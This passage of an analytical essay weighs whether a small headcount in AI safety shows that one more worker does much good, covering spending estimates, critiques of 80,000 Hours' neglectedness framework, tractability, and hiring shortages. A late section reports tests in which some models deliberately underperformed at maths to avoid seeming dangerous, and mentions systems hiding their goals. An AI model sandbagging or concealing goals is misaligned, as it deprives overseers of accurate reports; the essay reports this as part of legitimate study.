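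The best level of spending depends on what the money can achieve. *preventing the terminator scenario*, a newsletter post about the model, lists variations on a main case in which spending can halve the risk. If spending can cut the risk by only 20%, the best level is 5.9% of GDP. If spending is as effective as in the main case but the risk is half as large, the figure is 8.3%, and if future generations count it is 29.5%.

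*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports an even higher willingness to pay: at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1%. The calculation assumes the payments remove the risk entirely, so it measures the value of safety without estimating how much of it researchers could deliver.

One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. That is less than half of what the four technology companies are investing in 2026 and at least 300 times current funding for AI safety. If $300 billion were the right amount, the last dollar of it would buy a dollar's worth of benefit, and under logarithmic returns an extra dollar today would buy about $300 worth. The case for spending more would hold even if Jones's assumptions were wrong by a factor of ten, but it would fail if extra money could not buy work that reduces the risk.

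## Does a low headcount show that one more person does much good?

A headcount can't show whether extra work would reduce the risk, because it measures current effort, not what the next person would achieve. Critics of 80,000 Hours' framework have objected to inferring the next person's impact from a headcount since at least 2017, and some of their objections are much stronger than others.

### Returns that don't diminish

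*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the assumption that early workers achieve the most. Work on some problems does almost no good until it is complete. For example, a vaccine that is three-quarters finished protects nobody. If such a project needs a fixed amount of work and people finish it, the first hour contributes as much as the last. The essay's examples include AI, if any deviation from a perfect design would be disastrous.

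Three made-up problems show how much depends on this. In the first, which is Cotton-Barratt's model, success is equally likely to take 10 to 100 workers, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000, so the 1/N rule holds. In the second, success is known to take between 900 and 1,100 workers. In the third, workers make each other more productive, so the share of the problem solved grows with the square of their number and reaches 100% at 10,000 workers. The table shows how much one more worker adds to the chance of success or, in the third problem, to the share solved.

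| Workers already there | Difficulty unknown | Difficulty known | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14% | 0 | 0.0002% |
| 1,000 | 0.014% | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| 3,000 | 0.005% | 0 | 0.006% |

If the problem's difficulty is known, one more person in a field of 100 adds nothing unless about 800 others follow. If returns are increasing, one more person adds ten times as much value in a field of 1,000 as in a field of 100.

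The 1/N rule can hold even for an all-or-nothing problem, but it fails when people have a good idea of how much work success will take. A reader of a related forum post called logarithmic returns "an ignorance prior", meaning a starting assumption for someone who knows nothing about a problem's structure. The reader's counterexample was the Covid-19 vaccine. Nobody had worked on one when the disease appeared, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have vaccinated billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

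Nobody knows the difficulty of AI safety to within a factor of ten, which favours the logarithm. Partial progress probably has some value too. 80,000 Hours describes a broad strategy called defence in depth, in which developers combine several imperfect safeguards. Each added safeguard could lower the risk a little.

A separate problem in very small fields is that the first person has to do the set-up work, starting with learning the subject without any earlier work to build on. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius describes this problem after looking into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody worked on these topics, which at first seemed purely an advantage. AI safety researchers did much of their field's set-up work years ago.

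The essay also objects that returns diminish at different speeds for different problems. Building robust global governance involves vastly more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, so its easy tasks should last longer. People also don't reliably do the best work first, so a crowded field can still have excellent opportunities. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, the essay found only four that seemed to focus on factory farming.

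A field can also be nearly empty for good reason. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that neglectedness is a weak guide when other people share your values, are well informed and act fairly rationally, since they would already have taken the good opportunities. The reason a field is small may therefore matter more than its size. Berger's point about people not yet born is a decent explanation for why so few people work on AI risk.

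### How much can tractability vary?

Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, argues that most problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. If one problem could easily be a million times more tractable than another, headcounts would be nearly useless. Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved after one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most problems that can be solved at all are easier than that, and gives a Mars colony as an example of a very hard one that still is. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and such problems are rare. Most problems should therefore have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling.

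This argument implies that if two problems are equally large but one gets more than a hundred times the resources of the other, a difference in tractability can hardly offset that gap. The career guide's funding figures for climate change and for AI alignment and control differ by a factor of about a hundred.

The argument assumes that returns are roughly logarithmic, that the problem is solvable in theory, and that somebody has a plan of attack. It can't be used to rebut the objection about thresholds, because it assumes that objection is wrong. When a reader asked whether the post assumed its conclusion, Kwa replied that the post assumed tractability changes little with neglectedness, and derived the hundredfold range from that.

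Having a plan matters most for AI. Nobody funds teleportation research, however few people work on it, because nobody would know where to start. Another reader noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in AI safety, saw no promising way to tackle the core of the AI problem. If the institute was right, the hundredfold range doesn't apply. Wiblin's guess of 1% per doubling, already at the bottom of the range, implies that expanding the field from 100 people to 100,000 would remove only about a tenth of the risk.

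Careless use of the range can also make a project look better than it is. Suppose a plan to vaccinate 100 people is redefined as work on a larger problem, which includes another 100,000 people whom nobody can reach because they live in a war zone. The problem is now about 1,000 times larger and just as neglected. Anyone who assumes that tractability has fallen by at most a factor of 100 will conclude that the plan is now at least ten times better, although the money still goes to the same 100 people. This mistake is easy to make with "preventing AI catastrophe", which includes dangers that nobody yet knows how to reduce.

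### Does the formula assume its own answer?

Suppose 1,000 people work on a problem and you estimate that doubling their number would solve 1% of it. You presumably reached that estimate by imagining what the second thousand would do. You could then have divided 1% by 1,000 to get the average newcomer's contribution, without a separate term for neglectedness. *Against neglectedness* compares the extra terms to multiplying and dividing by the number of dragons in Westeros. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, grants that the three factors multiply to give expected value under idealised definitions, but notes that they are then no longer a rule of thumb and that people probably don't use them that way.

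The usual defence is that the separate questions are easier to answer and check. Most people would struggle to say how much good $1,000 does in AI safety, but may have some sense of what a field twice as large could do. This is fair, provided the estimate of tractability isn't based on the headcount. If someone rates AI risk as tractable because few people have tried, they have counted neglectedness twice.

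For some problems, it is clearly better to estimate the value of more work directly. In a paper on human extinction, Jason Matheny estimated that a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids would save lives at $2.50 each, without needing to know how many people worked on asteroids. AI risk has no record like that of past asteroid impacts to calculate from. A rough alternative is to imagine adding about 400 people like those already in technical safety research. If they produced 50–100% as much in a year as the current field does, their value would depend much more on what the field achieved last year than on the headcount.

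*Against neglectedness* concludes that even a brief look at a problem is much better evidence than its neglectedness. That seems right, and 80,000 Hours partly agrees. It replied that the framework also includes personal fit, which can make a hundredfold difference between causes for a given person. That is larger than the thirtyfold difference between a field of 100 people and one of 3,000. It later added that its overall view already put AI safety and climate change closer together than the formula does, though in the same order.

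### Neglected solutions in crowded problems

The formula uses the number of people working on a problem, which depends on how the problem is defined, and that is partly a matter of choice. If helping one particular poor person who receives no aid is defined as a cause, that cause is infinitely neglected, although helping that person is no more cost-effective than helping anyone else in the same position.

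*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, a forum post from 2023, proposes counting the resources behind each solution instead. Governments and donors spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that goes to preparing to feed people if a nuclear winter destroys harvests. The post also gave a climate example. Its author thought only a few organisations were protecting rainforests, but a reader who knew the field replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded. People can easily mistake a solution they haven't heard much about for one that nobody is pursuing.

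Within AI safety, a popular line of research may have more people than it can use while a neighbouring one has almost none, and the total for the field doesn't show this. But counting the people working on each solution is more useful to a donor than to a student, because the best solutions will probably change during a five-year degree, whereas knowledge of a broad field should keep some of its value.

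### Can the field use another applicant?

A job-seeker adds nothing to a field that can't employ them. A review of AI safety hiring, compiled in spring 2026 from about three years of published material, found that most kinds of work were short of people, but rarely of beginners.

| Type of work | Supply | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 2,000–2,500 fellows expected to finish in 2026; many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants | Senior researchers, research managers, security experts |
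| Policy and governance | 15–20 fellowships, with perhaps several hundred fellows a year | People with both technical and policy skills, experienced political operators |
| Operations and building the field | Often hundreds of applicants per job, almost none suitable | Senior managers who know the field |
| Grantmaking | 30–60 grantmakers worldwide | Grantmakers generally |
| Founding and leading organisations | No systematic data | Probably leaders, on anecdotal evidence |

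Junior researchers need mentors, who are scarce, so organisations select heavily for people who can work alone. Someone at 80,000 Hours, replying to *Against neglectedness*, suggested a formula that treats money and talent as inputs that need each other: effective resources equal the square root of one times the square root of the other. If the two inputs are instead 900 junior researchers and 100 senior ones, effective resources are √900 × √100 = 300. One more junior researcher raises that total by about 0.06%, and one more senior researcher by 0.5%. A plain headcount gives 0.1% for either, which is nearly double the junior's contribution and a fifth of the senior's. The 900 and 100 are invented, but the direction of the difference fits what hiring managers report.

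New people may still be useful, despite the review's findings. MATS, a leading research fellowship, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organisations. Less prestigious programmes may do worse, and nobody has good data on them. Many technical fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, so someone who meets their standard may not displace anyone. A shortage also makes the scarce roles more valuable. Some 30 to 60 grantmakers handle hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so one more increases their number by 2% to 3%.

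The evidence is patchy. The reviewer had been in the field for four months, relied heavily on MATS and on grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, and found almost no public information about hiring at policy organisations. The reviewer also couldn't find a reliable 2026 count of people working full-time on AI safety, a figure the neglectedness argument depends on.

### Work that would happen anyway, and work that does harm

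A safety researcher's contribution is the difference between what happens with them and what would have happened without them. 80,000 Hours concedes in a footnote to its profile of the problem that market incentives might already be enough to drive some safety work, because safer systems are often better products. In that case, an extra researcher would bring the benefits a bit sooner, but would also speed up capabilities and leave less time to deal with the risks.

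*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post about jobs at AI companies, argues that companies can use tests for dangerous capabilities as targets for improvement, and that a deeper understanding of how neural networks work could make the networks more efficient at everything. If so, some work done in the name of safety has a negative effect. A low headcount doesn't rule this out, because dividing by a small N makes a newcomer's effect large, whether it is good or bad.

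Doubts about whether the work helps or harms extend to policy. A reader of Kwa's post recalled Luke Muehlhauser, who has made grants in AI governance, saying that nearly all the interventions he examines are about as likely to do harm as good.

The objection that someone else would do the work anyway is weaker than it looks in at least some areas. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argues that the leading companies still have too few people for many of their safety projects, and that published results can help their competitors too. Commercial pressure works best on faults that customers notice. 80,000 Hours argues that it would not reliably fix a system that hides its goals, because the company might believe the product was safe. Research on detecting hidden goals is therefore less likely to get done anyway than research on making chatbots follow instructions.

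80,000 Hours takes both concerns seriously in its career advice. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* warns that some jobs at these companies could be extremely harmful, but argues that a safety, governance or security role can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. On this view, the decision depends on the details of the job rather than the size of the field.

### When AI systems do part of the research

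Safety research already relies heavily on AI, according to 80,000 Hours, so headcount no longer measures the total effort that the formula needs. How this changes the value of one more person depends on how human and AI work combine.

Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety and AI systems do the work of another 3,000. If the AI work is interchangeable with human work, the total effort equals that of 4,000 people, and a newcomer adds 0.025% instead of the 0.1% they would add without AI. If every researcher, including the newcomer, gets the same set of AI assistants, the newcomer still adds 0.1%. If the amount of AI labour is fixed and the square-root formula applies, the newcomer adds 0.05%.

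None of these is above 0.1%, because one more person can't increase the effective effort by more than 1/N as long as doubling both people and AI labour doubles that effort. With AI labour, every researcher gets more done, so together they use up the easy discoveries faster. Under logarithmic returns, AI labour can therefore reduce the value of one more person below what we would estimate from the headcount, but can't raise it above that.

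Future AI labour also affects how much good one more person does. If 1,000 people work for ten years before some deadline, they put in 10,000 worker-years. If AI systems add the equivalent of 90,000 more in that time, an extra human worker-year adds only a tenth as much to the chance of success as it would without them.

The reduction should be smallest for work that AI systems can't be trusted to do. 80,000 Hours cites tests by Apollo Research in which some models did worse than they could at maths when they had reason to think a good score would count as a dangerous capability. A model that did the same in safety research could undermine it, so somebody has to check the results. Junior researchers are more exposed. The 2026 hiring review reports that advances in AI are shifting demand towards senior people, as one would expect if AI systems were replacing beginners and assisting the people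 who direct them.

### When would AI safety stop being neglected?

In 2023 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum had heard well-informed people suggest that AI safety might no longer be neglected, and asked what that would look like. One answer set an absolute standard, based on climate change and national defence. Governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars, tens of thousands of people might work on strategy and law alone, and many more would help simply because it was their job. There would also be backup plans, like geoengineering for the climate. AI safety gets up to $1 billion a year in grants and government money, less than a hundredth of the spending this standard requires.

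The same participant added that people may mean only that AI safety is no longer so neglected that it automatically beats every other cause, even for someone much better suited to another cause. Another participant suggested that the field would stop being neglected once good solutions were on course to arrive in time. Someone replied that neglectedness should refer to resources, and that the chance of success belongs under tractability.

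*Everything is neglected* argues that nearly every cause gets less than it "should", so a relative test, which compares a cause with the others a donor is considering, is more useful. One participant in the 2023 discussion had worked through such a test using work on pandemics that threaten human survival, which then received roughly $1 billion a year after adjusting for quality. If that problem were ten times less important and tractable than AI safety, an extra dollar would do equal good in either area once AI safety received $10 billion. If it were a hundred times less, the figure would be $100 billion. A moderate advantage in pandemic work would be enough to tip the choice for some people well before AI safety funding reached either figure. At the tenfold weighting, the participant estimated that this would happen when AI safety received about $1 billion.

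The career guide's newer figures give a less stable answer. With $1 billion for AI safety, $10 billion for worst-case pandemics and the same tenfold weighting, an extra dollar does a hundred times more good in AI safety. If only the pandemic work that 80,000 Hours thinks most useful is counted, at under $100 million, the advantage disappears. That comparison is unfair to AI safety because it sets the best pandemic work against the whole AI safety field, but someone choosing between two particular jobs would want to count only the most useful work in both fields.
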